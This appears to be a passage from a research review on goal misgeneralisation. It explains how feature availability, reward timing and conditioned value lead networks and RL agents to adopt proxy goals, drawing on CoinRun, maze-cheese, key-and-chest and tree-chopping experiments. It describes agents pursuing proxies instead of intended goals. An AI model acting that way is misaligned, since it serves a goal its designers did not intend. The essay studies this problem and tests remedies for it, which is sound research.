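Hermann and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel to derive how predictivity and availability trade off in networks with one very wide hidden layer. A linear network's sensitivity to a feature does not depend on availability, but a ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of availability and μ, a quantity that increases with predictivity. By this rule, a ReLU network becomes more sensitive to a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 than to a core feature with 0.9 once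 the shortcut is about 1.24 times as available. The derivation approximates the kernel and assumes that examples with the same label vary little, so it predicts the direction of the bias more reliably than its size.

The team then used pictures. In one test, the shortcut was the colour of a circle and the core feature was the colour of a square. ResNet-18 relied more on the circle's colour when the circle was larger. When the circle had four times the area of the square, the network was biased towards the circle's colour even when it was less predictive than the square's.

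In photographs of waterbirds and land birds, the bird agreed with the label 99% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, ResNet-18 made many more mistakes on birds in the wrong setting, far more than the best classifier would have. A similar test, in which a smile was the shortcut for labelling faces "attractive", showed the same pattern. The researchers then made the background less available by enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the scenery or removing its colour. Each change improved the network's accuracy on birds in the wrong setting.

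### Parities of different lengths

A feature can be made more available by enlarging its input or by making it simpler to compute. Paren (2026) takes the second approach in *Sometimes less is more*. Each feature is a string of d bits, and its value is the parity (odd or even) of a hidden half of those bits. Paren set predictivity by how often this value agreed with the label, and availability by the length of the string. An 8-bit string has 70 possible hidden halves, and a 16-bit string has 12,870.

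The study compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. When trained on a single feature that was always correct, both could reliably learn strings of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples. An algebraic method could find the hidden half of a 16-bit string from a few dozen such examples, so long strings are hard for these networks to learn mainly because of how they learn.

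Transformers coped better than perceptrons when a feature often disagreed with the label, because they tended to learn the parity instead of memorising the noisy examples, as the perceptrons did. Perceptrons handled long strings better and improved steadily with more data. But the transformers had about 35 times as many weights and a different learning rate and, unlike the perceptrons, used two techniques that discourage memorisation. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the difference comes from the architecture.

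Paren next gave the networks two features at once. The first had 8 bits and a predictivity of 0.85, and the second had 6 to 12 bits and a predictivity of 0.5 to 1. With at least 80,000 training examples, both designs used the more predictive feature in every case, so they could favor an easier but less reliable feature only when data was scarcer.

Easy features interfered more when there were more of them. In another experiment, five short strings each agreed with the label 60% of the time, and one longer string always agreed with it. A majority vote of the five short strings would be right only about 68% of the time, so learning the longer string would have improved accuracy substantially. With 8,000 examples, both designs struggled to use the longer string once it reached 10 bits, or 14 bits if the short strings had only 2 bits each. Yet they classified about 99.9% of their training examples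 correctly, which means they had memorised the cases that the short strings got wrong.

Both designs could learn a 16-bit string from 8,000 examples when it was the only feature. The failure at 10 bits when the weak features were also present suggests that those features interfered, much as one cue overshadows another. The longer input may also have added to the difficulty, because it gave the networks more irrelevant bits to rule out.

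### Measuring availability before training

Availability can explain or predict a trained network's preference only if someone can measure it without looking at that preference. Suppose an engineer says her robot drives to the lamp because the lamp is more available than the dock. If her only evidence is that the robot drives to the lamp, her explanation is circular.

Much of the research on shortcuts does not meet this standard. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut, and proposes one based on which feature a model wrongly relies on when two features conflict. This is a sound way to detect a shortcut after training, but it does not explain why the model took it. Hermann and colleagues similarly inferred from ResNet-18's mistakes that backgrounds were more available than birds.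 Changing the backgrounds gave them independent evidence, because they could predict the effect of each change before training.

Researchers can set a feature's availability themselves in artificial data, as Hermann's team did with multipliers and Paren did with string lengths. In other data they need to measure it, for example by testing how easily they can decode the feature from an untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, passed pictures of coloured, textured shapes through image networks with random weights, then trained a linear decoder to identify each feature from the networks' internal activity. Colour was easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture.

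They then trained networks on pictures in which two of these features predicted the label perfectly. After training, colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier than texture, as in the untrained networks. But with the pictures of cats with elephant skin, networks relied more on texture than shape. Whether shape or texture is easier therefore depends on the pictures and the test.

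In a separate experiment, Hermann and Lampinen tested which of two features a network relied on. A linear layer could extract the easy feature, but the hard one required combining bits nonlinearly. The network relied on the easy feature even when that feature was right 80% of the time and the hard one was right 90% of the time. The easy feature had again been easier to decode from the network before training.

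The evidence for this method is thin because the researchers compared only two pairs of visual features, and random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. A linear decoder also cannot detect a feature that takes several steps to compute, even if the network could learn those steps quickly.

A second method measures how hard it is to learn a feature from a model's internal activity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) trains a small classifier to detect the feature and counts the bits needed to transmit the correct answers using the classifier's predictions. A classifier that becomes accurate after a few examples needs few bits, so a low count means the feature is easy to extract.

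Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, used this measure to predict what a language model would learn from rewards. They rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review positively if the prompt had a target feature and negatively if it did not. In one task, the target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating. In the main test, every training prompt contained both features or neither, so both features predicted the reward equally well.

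The researchers then tested the model on prompts that contained only the target feature or only the spurious one. Across their tasks, the model earned more reward on these prompts when the target had been easier to extract than the spurious feature. When the target was harder to extract, the model also needed more counterexamples, which are training prompts that contain only the spurious feature. To perform well on the test prompts, it needed counterexamples to make up 1% of its training data in one task, 5% in the rating task and 50% in a task that involved counting spaces.

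This experiment comes closest of these to forecasting a trained agent's goal, because the researchers measured extractability in advance and trained with rewards. But they used a small model and one spurious feature at a time, and they excluded runs in which training failed. The result is also a correlation. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), who introduced the test for ordinary fine-tuning in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, note that they did not show that extractability causes a model to use a feature. Showing this would require changing how easy a feature is to extract and seeing whether the model's reliance on it changes too. Hermann's experiments with backgrounds do this for image classifiers.

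Lim and colleagues similarly checked their own measure of availability, which uses the neural tangent kernel. When they enlarged a patch in the corner of digit images, the patch's measured availability rose. They also found that the measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

### Longer training, larger models and more varied data

More training helps only if the network is still making mistakes that the better feature would correct. The table shows both possibilities in Paren's transformers. It gives their accuracy on new examples of an 18-bit string that always agreed with the label. Guessing would score 50%.

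| Training examples | After 10,000 steps | With steps in proportion to the data |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 54% | 49% |
| 8,000 | 76% | 71% |
| 24,000 | 55% | 61% |
| 80,000 | 50% | 100% |

With 80,000 examples, 10,000 steps were too few even to fit the training data, but 100,000 steps were enough. Both columns in the row for 8,000 examples used 10,000 steps, so the five-point gap between them gives an idea of how much results vary between runs. But when the networks had five weak features to use, training for up to 100,000 steps did not help them learn a long string from 8,000 examples. They had already memorised the training data, which left almost no error to correct, as in gradient starvation.

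Using a larger model does not reliably fix the problem either. Hermann and colleagues found that extra layers increased shortcut bias. When Paren doubled a transformer's width and training steps and gave it 30 times as much data, the larger model learned parities less well than the smaller one. Training steps had increased much less than the data, so this result is better evidence of a poor choice of training steps and data than of a limit on large models. Both studies used networks far smaller than current language models.

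More data helps if it contains enough examples in which the features disagree. Paren's 80,000 examples included many, which is why networks could learn to use the better feature. The result still depended on the type of network. When Paren replaced the 8,000 examples with an endless supply of new ones, perceptrons became better at using the strong feature among five weak ones, but transformers often became worse. Without repeated examples to memorise, the transformers sometimes learned nothing.

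Changing the training method can weaken a network's dependence on local shape. In Burgert's tests, a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy after the finer shuffling, while one with basic training kept 28%. The modern recipe altered the pictures more, ran longer and used stronger methods to prevent overfitting, so the comparison does not show which change helped. Several other networks, including some trained with modern recipes, still depended heavily on local shape.

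Targeted changes to the data have a clearer effect. Repainting ImageNet made texture useless as a clue, and Cruz's counterexamples made the spurious feature unreliable. An engineer who suspects her robot is following the lamp can make the lamp unreliable too, by moving it away from the dock in some training rooms. The harder the dock is to recognise, the more of those rooms she is likely to need.

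## How the timing and frequency of reward favour some goals

Hermann and Paren trained their classifiers on examples that all had correct labels, so training could correct every mistake. An agent that learns from reward has no such labels. It must reach an outcome before it can learn that the outcome brings reward, so it more easily learns to pursue outcomes that it reaches early and often.

Suppose an agent has 10 possible actions at each step and starts by choosing at random. If one correct action earns a reward, the agent will succeed in about 1 attempt in 10. If the reward takes four correct actions in a row, and any mistake sends the agent back to the start, it will succeed in about 1 attempt in 10,000. A distant reward can require so much exploration (trying actions to see where they lead) that the agent never finds it.

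Learning to get easy rewards can also keep an agent from learning to get harder ones. Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016), in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, describe a young predator that can catch small prey with one action or large prey with a sequence of actions. It may have no preference at first, but its early successes will nearly all come from small prey. It then hunts small prey more often and gets less practice with large prey.

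A learner is much more likely to reach a reward if it sometimes starts close to it. Some black rats feed on pine seeds, which they reach by stripping the scales from a closed cone. In an experiment by Aisner and Terkel, rats failed to learn this in three months unless they received partly opened cones with the seeds showing. Animal trainers use the same principle when they teach the last step of a sequence first. Taught this way, a four-step sequence with 10 possible actions at each step takes about 4 × 10 = 40 attempts instead of 10,000, if one success is enough to learn each step.

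### Credit assignment and discounting

Once an agent finds a reward, its learning algorithm must determine which earlier actions helped. This problem is called credit assignment. If the cleaning robot reaches its dock after 200 moves, some of those moves were detours, and one success is not enough to identify them. Delay makes the problem harder for animals too. Rats can connect a taste with illness hours later, but Domjan treats this as an exception.

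Most reinforcement learning algorithms also discount future rewards. They maximise

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …,

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, so one point shrinks as follows:

| Further steps until the reward | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
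| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 500 | Almost 0 | 0.007 | 0.61 |

The discount factor γ can change which outcome is best for the agent. Suppose the agent can have one point after 10 steps or two points after 100. If γ is 0.99, these are worth 0.90 and 0.73, so the agent should take the nearer reward. If γ is 0.999, they are worth 0.99 and 1.81, so it should wait. The two rewards are worth the same when γ is about 0.992.

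Engineers have several reasons to discount future rewards. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an agent with a single reward at the end of a task and no discounting has no incentive to finish sooner. According to *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), discounting can also represent uncertainty about when a task will end, and it makes learning more stable because distant rewards are hard to estimate.

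Often, though, the designers care about the undiscounted total and discount only to make learning easier. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with agents moving along a row of nine positions. Moving right earned points, moving left lost one, and reaching the right-hand end earned a bonus. After 5,000 steps of training, agents did best with discount factors between 0.5 and 0.9. The best discount factor also depends on the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), higher discount factors helped with two reward functions, especially on larger problems, but tended to hurt with a third.

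Reward clipping changes the objective in another way. Atari games have very different scoring systems, so engineers often limit every reward to between −1 and 1 so that they can use the same training settings for all the games. Hessel and colleagues note that if every reward in a game is larger than 1, the agent learns to score as often as possible instead of as much as possible. Three 10-point prizes give it a total reward of 3, while one 100-point prize gives it a reward of 1. An agent that prefers the small prizes has learned exactly what its training rewarded, so this is not goal misgeneralisation.

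Discounting by a constant factor poorly describes how animals weigh delay. A person might prefer one sweet today to two tomorrow, but prefer two sweets in 31 days to one in 30. A constant factor rules out this reversal, because moving both options 30 days further away multiplies their values by the same amount.

### How a means becomes rewarding

Discounting determines how much a distant reward is worth, but the agent still has to learn which early actions lead to it. Animals can do this through conditioned reinforcement, in which something that reliably precedes a reward becomes rewarding itself. A dog that often hears a click before food will learn new behaviour just to hear the click.

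Enquist and colleagues put this into a model they call chaining. An animal in situation S performs behaviour B and finds itself in situation S′. The model tracks three values:

- u(S′) is the inborn value of the new situation, such as the taste of food.
- w(S′) is the conditioned value that the new situation has gained through learning.
- v(S, B) is the animal's estimate of how good it is to do B in S.

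After each step, two of these change:

Δv(S, B) = α_v [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S, B)]

Δw(S) = α_w [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

The learning rates α_v and α_w set the size of the changes. Without w, the first equation is the single-cue Rescorla-Wagner rule applied to actions, and an agent using it can learn only the last step before the reward. Adding w lets an action gain value by leading to a situation with conditioned value, even if that situation has no inborn value.

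Take a sequence of three situations that ends in food worth 1. Suppose the animal always acts correctly, both learning rates are 0.5, and waiting costs nothing. The conditioned values then grow like this:

| Attempts | Three steps from food | Two steps | One step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Many | 1 | 1 | 1 |

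Value moves back from the food one situation at a time. Temporal difference learning works similarly in artificial agents, except that it usually discounts delayed rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the final values would be 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so situations closer to the reward would stay more attractive.

Chaining can make long sequences learnable. Young chimpanzees in Guinea take years to learn to crack nuts with stones. They must perform five correct behaviours in sequence, out of about 40 that they try, which makes roughly 100 million possible sequences. A simulated learner found the right one in about 1,500 attempts, helped by mild penalties for mistakes and an occasional open nut stolen from the mother.

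The model can also learn to give up a small, early reward. In another simulation, it could take a reward of 1 at once or wait for a reward of 5. It began by taking the small reward because it found that one first. With experience it learned to wait, because the situation after waiting gained conditioned value. The model has no discount factor, only a small penalty for each step. An agent with a low discount factor would keep preferring the small reward however long it trained.

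Conditioned value can also favour the wrong choice. In an experiment by Cronin, pigeons could peck a red light, which led to food a minute later, or a green light, which did not. For one group, pecking red turned on a yellow light, then a blue one, then brought food. Pecking green turned on blue, then yellow, and brought no food. Blue was the last thing the birds saw before food, so it gained value, and pecking green was the quickest way to get it. These pigeons chose green about 90% of the time and missed most of the food they could have earned. For another group, each choice led to its own colour throughout the delay, and those birds chose red about 95% of the time.

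Cronin's pigeons had come to pursue the blue light. But Singh, Lewis and colleagues note in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that, in animals, conditioned reinforcers lose their effect unless the reward they predict keeps following them. If an artificial agent's weights stay fixed after training, however, a means that no longer leads to reward will remain as attractive to it as before.

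*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an assistant that infers a person's goals from her choices. If she picks vegetables over ice cream for her health, the assistant may conclude that she likes their taste. The paper constructs a case in which confusing means with ends in this way leads to very bad outcomes. The error there comes from misreading someone else's goals, not from conditioned reinforcement.

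### Inborn tendencies and the Brelands' animals

The chaining model represents inborn tendencies through its adjustable numbers. The values u determine what an animal ultimately seeks. The starting values of v produce inborn responses, like the toads' attacks on prey. The learning rate α_v can differ for each pair of situations, as Garcia and Koelling's results require, and α_w controls what can become a conditioned reinforcer.

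The remaining number, β, affects which behaviours the animal tries. The probability of choosing a behaviour is proportional to exp(βv), so a higher β makes the choice more sensitive to value. If β differs between behaviours, the animal can favour one that it values less. A squirrel holding a nut, for example, might have a high β for biting, prying and turning it. This bias speeds up learning by reducing the number of behaviours the animal tries. Halving that number cuts the number of possible four-step sequences to a sixteenth.

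Inborn tendencies can also disrupt behaviour that an animal has already learned. Breland and Breland (1961), in *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, reported several cases from a business that had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. The Brelands taught a raccoon to earn food by dropping a coin into a metal box. He picked up the coin easily but was reluctant to let it go. When they required two coins, he spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. He did this more and more, although it brought no food.

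Pigs had to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each reward. They worked quickly at first, but over weeks or months they began to drop the coins, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig took about 10 minutes to move four coins six feet, and did not earn enough to eat. Some chickens that had learned to peck plastic capsules off a slide began dragging them into the cage and pounding them on the floor.

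The Brelands called this instinctive drift. The new behaviours resembled the ways each species gets food in nature. Raccoons rub the shells off crayfish, pigs root in the ground, and chickens break open seed pods. Making the pigs hungrier made the problem worse, so the animals were not simply losing interest in food.

Another possible explanation is what B. F. Skinner called superstition, in which an animal repeats whatever it happened to be doing when a reward arrived. This could explain why chickens that had only to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds often started scratching it. The food came anyway, so it could have reinforced the scratching by accident. But the raccoon's rubbing delayed his food, so the food should have reinforced letting go of the coins. Cattle Dog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms* quotes her recollection that Skinner at first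 thought the couple were abandoning his approach.

The chaining model combines learning with instinct. Enquist and colleagues simulated the raccoon by setting β to 3 for keeping the coin and 1 for everything else. If the raccoon values keeping the coin at 1 and depositing it at 2, he would keep it 27% of the time with equal βs of 1. With the bias, he keeps it 73% of the time, because exp(3 × 1) is about 20 and exp(1 × 2) is only about 7. The model also explains why the misbehaviour starts late. Multiplying the value of keeping the coin by 3 makes no difference while that value is zero. The coin gains conditioned value by leading to food, so the misbehaviour can start only after training has begun to work.

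The researchers applied a general version of this model to pigeons that peck a light before food arrives and rats that run on a wheel before eating. However, they chose β to produce the raccoon's behaviour and did not simulate the effect of hunger. The model allows β to depend on hunger, so it could fit the pigs' behaviour, but it did not predict it. The stronger evidence is that the misbehaviour matched each species' natural feeding, which researchers can observe before any training. The Brelands' main examples also all used food, so they do not show whether the misbehaviour depended on the type of reward. A raccoon that earned an escape from noise might have rubbed the coins just as much.

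Trained agents are less likely to drift in this way. The pigs' habits lost them food during training, and in the model such habits persist because β is inborn and learning cannot change it. Reinforcement learning can usually adjust all of an agent's weights, so it would tend to weaken a habit that loses reward, but not a proxy that loses none during training.

### Dense proxies and sparse goals

A reward is dense if an agent encounters it often and sparse if the agent encounters it rarely. Langosco and colleagues expected denser proxies to be easier to learn. They trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. Opening a chest used up a key and earned a reward, but picking up a key earned nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest,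 although half the keys were useless. It sometimes tried to collect the keys shown in its on-screen inventory.

The researchers propose that the agent may have learned to seek keys because keys were less sparse than opened chests. But the agent was never rewarded for keys, so having more of them could not have given it more reward to learn from. Conditioned reinforcement could explain why it learned to seek them anyway. The training method used a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward, much as w does in the chaining model. Because keys led to chests in training, the critic's estimates could have become higher for situations with more keys and stayed higher in the test.

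A simpler explanation is that chests were plentiful in training, so the number of keys limited how much reward the agent could earn, and looking for keys was a good strategy. The experiment cannot separate this explanation from the one based on density, because it did not vary how often or how soon a key led to reward.

Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, varied the timing of a reward. Their agents had to help one another past lasers to reach the exits of a grid. At first, crossing a laser earned no reward. The researchers then added a reward for each agent's first crossing of each laser, calculated so that the best policy stayed the same, and gave it either immediately or one to four steps later. Across 30 runs for each delay, agents learned better policies when the reward came sooner, although the density of reward was identical.

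They also showed that reward density can be misleading. On a map with 101 possible moves, three of which earned a reward, they removed up to four unrewarded moves. This raised the density from 3/101 to as much as 3/97, but an agent moving at random then found the exit less often. The position of a reward can therefore matter more than its frequency. However, these experiments measured how well agents learned a whole task, not whether they would keep crossing lasers once doing so served no purpose.

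Rewarding an agent for a means to a goal can help it reach that goal. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) simulated agents in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. They scored agents only on how much they ate, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers compared 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every function that beat the best food-only function also penalised thirst. The best penalty was small (0.04 per step), and agents neglected food if being free of thirst was too rewarding.

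In a later experiment, Singh and colleagues put food in closed boxes but left the boxes empty for the first half of each agent's life. The best reward function penalised hungry agents slightly less when they opened a box, so they had learned to reach and open boxes by the time food appeared. *ARM-FM* (2025) similarly reports that an agent rewarded for subgoals mastered these first, then quickly learned to reach the sparsely rewarded final goal. However, all these agents received rewards for intermediate steps as well as the final goal. The results explain why designers might reward a dense proxy, but not why an agent would adopt a proxy that its designers never rewarded.

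Agents can also pursue an intermediate step because they have not yet discovered the final goal. In *Trajectory-Oriented Policy Optimization with Sparse Rewards* (2024), agents had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure. A standard agent often learned only to fetch the key and never reached the treasure. Langosco's agent, by contrast, knew how to open chests, so its interest in surplus keys is better evidence of a misdirected goal. Other causes can produce a similar interest. Arghal and colleagues found that a key still influenced a language model's path through a grid after they removed the door that the key opened, although they had not trained the model with rewards for finding keys.

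A proxy can also persist because the situations that would correct it are rare. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, analysed this for tasks whose total reward lies between 0 and 1. If the lamp and the dock are in different places in one training room in 1,000, a robot that always seeks the lamp loses at most 0.001 of reward on average. Training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible score can therefore leave the proxy in place. Their theorem shows that this can happen, but it does not establish whether the learner will favour the proxy, and it applies to sparse proxies as well as dense ones.

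Researchers could test the role of timing directly by training several groups of agents on keys and chests, with the same number of each, and varying only the delay between picking up a key and being able to use it. They would need to train the groups until all of them opened chests equally well, then place all the agents in the same mazes with surplus keys. If agents trained with shorter delays collected more surplus keys, timing would have affected which goal they learned as well as how quickly they learned the task.

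## Which goals game-playing agents pick up when several fit

The agent that collected surplus keys comes from experiments by Langosco and colleagues, who were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation in trained agents. They modified games from Procgen, a collection of simple arcade games with randomly generated levels. The agents saw only pixels and normally trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. An agent trained on only a few levels may memorise sequences of moves, which would leave it unable to pursue any goal competently in a new level, even the wrong one.

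### The coin and the cheese

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues tested the agent in levels with the coin in a random place, it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses this experiment as its example of goal misgeneralisation.

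An agent that runs to the right will hit many coins by accident, so the number it collects means little without a comparison. Armstrong and colleagues trained a similar agent and tested it on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple script that moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. They think the agent's small advantage probably came from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten random seeds, which set the random choices in a training run. Their agents earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible as when it was visible.

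The agent's behavior fit both "go right" and "go to the wall", so Langosco's team built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and kept going every time. But its critic's estimates of future reward were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. The critic had therefore learned a different proxy from the one the agent pursued. A researcher who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

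In another game, a mouse earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner.

A newer experiment suggests that agents learn to head for a corner first because it is simpler than going to the cheese. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, used an open 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of the training episodes and in a random square in the rest. In the run they illustrate, the agent first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then headed for the top left, passing through the cheese if it could, and only later went straight to the cheese.

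The researchers measured the complexity of these policies with the local learning coefficient, λ. A low λ means that many nearby settings of the weights perform almost as well, so the policy needs less precise weights. Their estimates of λ rose sharply each time the agent moved to a better policy. They also proved that an idealised learner approximately minimises

F = nG + λ log n,

where n is the number of episodes and G is the policy's regret, the average reward it misses compared with the best possible policy. The simpler policy wins at first because n is small. The better one takes over when n/log n exceeds the difference in λ divided by the difference in G.

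Suppose that going to the cheese has a λ 20 higher than going to the corner and earns 0.01 more reward per episode. The learner would switch from the corner to the cheese after about 20,000 episodes. If levels with the cheese outside the corner were ten times rarer, the advantage would shrink to 0.001 and the switch would take about 250,000 episodes. Nobody has yet worked out how closely gradient descent follows this idealised learner, and the experiment covers only one small grid.

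### Felled trees and a false guide

The coin agent could not learn from its mistakes in the test levels. Shah and colleagues built an environment in which the agent never stops learning and its own success puts it in a new situation. The agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid with up to ten trees and earns one point for each tree it chops down. New trees appear more often when more trees are standing. The paper's formula gives a chance of a new tree of about 29% with nine trees left, 9% with one and one in a million with none.

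At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster always earned more, so "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" fitted its experience equally well. As it improved, it cut down every tree in most of the 256 copies of the environment and then earned almost nothing for a long time. It eventually learned to spare trees when few were left, and the forest and the agent's reward recovered. With the chance of regrowth on bare ground set to zero, the agent still cut down every tree, and the forest never grew back.

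This case is less clear than the coin example. An agent that has rarely seen a sparse forest has had little chance to learn that sparse forests grow slowly, so its mistake may be partly due to not knowing this.

Another of Shah's examples is harder to explain this way. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. In training, a partner bot sometimes demonstrated the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced this bot with one that always went to the wrong spheres. The agent followed the new bot too and did far worse than one that moved at random, even though its input included the penalties it was receiving.

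Shah and colleagues designed many of their environments to produce goal misgeneralisation, and they note that such examples are weak evidence of how often it happens. They did not design the agent with the partner to produce it, so that case is somewhat better evidence that the problem arises on its own. However, the agent's developers had also trained the network to predict the partner's position, which may have made the partner unusually easy for the agent to use.

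### A yellow gem or a red line

The coin and cheese experiments set position against appearance, but Langosco and colleagues also tested colour against shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, placed at random in each maze, then offered it a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 episodes, not counting those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The agent seems to have relied more on colour than shape, although shape usually mattered more in Brown and Young's mazes.

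Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with the original test. The game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time, so in many episodes the agent could not have chosen the red line by sight.

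They built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible and the colours were pure. Each agent took about 40 minutes to train instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000. They first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the training levels. Most of these agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. But when the line was green instead of red, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

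The explanation lies in how a computer stores colour. A picture consists of three grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either channel. Against a black background, the objects look like this:

| Object | In the red channel | In the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training target) | Line | Line |
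| Red line | Line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |

An agent that relies on the green channel cannot see the red line, so it goes to the gem. If the line is green, it looks to this agent exactly like the training target. An agent that relies on the red channel sees a red line as the training target and cannot see a green one. An apparent preference for colour over shape may therefore be a search for the right shape in only one channel.

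Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this by training 100 more agents with black backgrounds. When offered a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. Those that preferred green also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. The agents in the earlier runs had agreed more about the red line, probably because their patterned backgrounds contained unequal amounts of red, green and blue.

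This account is incomplete. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it seems to have learned something about both shape and colour. The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, which appears only in the red channel. A yellow line looks identical in that channel, so these agents should have preferred it to a red gem, but they split about evenly between the two. The researchers could not explain why, and they warn that their maze may be too simple for agents to learn general ideas of colour or shape.

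### How much one agent can tell us

Langosco's 102 episodes measure one agent's preference fairly well, but they are much weaker evidence of what the same training would produce next time. Even a sample of several agents can be misleading. If only 55% of agents preferred the gem, all five agents in a sample would still prefer it about 5% of the time.

More seeds do not solve the problem if the test stays the same. Langosco and colleagues reported consistent behaviour across several seeds, and most of the first 100 agents in the simplified maze showed the same preference when tested with the red line and the gem. The results differed only when the researchers tried a green line. Establishing a general bias towards colour would have required many agents and several pairs of objects, including pairs that separate the channels.

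Rare preferences are harder still to find. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and gave each 11 choices. Only one agent was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one agent in 500 behaves in an unusual way, a researcher needs to train about 1,500 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Training that many is practical for agents in a small maze but not for a large language model, which a developer may train only once.

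### More varied levels

The simplest remedy is to include some training levels in which the proxy and the goal lead to different behavior. Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to pursue the coin when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. Shah's team placed the coin anywhere in the last 20% of every level, and their agents then found it anywhere in the test levels. This shows that the network could learn to seek the coin, but hadn't done so in the original levels because following the proxy worked almost as well.

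It was harder to train the agent to pursue the cheese. Langosco's team placed the cheese at random within a square region in the corner and increased the region's size from 1 to 16. Larger regions helped, but the agent kept using location until the region was quite large. A mouse that heads for the corner still gets close to cheese near the corner, so this variation penalises the proxy only slightly.

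Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three mazes based on Langosco's and varied the share of training levels in which the proxy and the goal required different behaviour, to measure how many such levels an agent needs to learn the goal. In two of the mazes, one with cheese in the corner and one with keys and chests, agents given ordinary training pursued the proxy until this share reached about 10%. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. Longer training helped a little. At a share of 0.1%, agents in the third maze gradually stopped chasing the dish after 200 million steps, but at lower shares even 1.5 billion steps made little difference.

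A level can also lack variety because it ends too soon. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples while monsters chased them. The agents could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained in 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around. In longer tests, they kept collecting shields after destroying all the monsters, and got fewer apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

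These experiments all depended on the researchers already knowing the proxy. An engineer who has never noticed the lamp above her robot's dock has no reason to move it to test whether the robot is heading for the lamp or the dock.

### Several possible goals

Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the coin agent without giving it any reward in the new levels. Their program, ACE, first compared pictures from rewarded and unrewarded moments in training. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in a random place, recorded images from them, and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

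An agent can hedge by maximising the average of the two. Alternatively, a person can look at one picture typical of each candidate and choose the right one, after which the agent trains on it for another 100,000 steps. The results on 50,000 levels were:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.42% |
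| ACE, reward chosen by a person | 71.70% |

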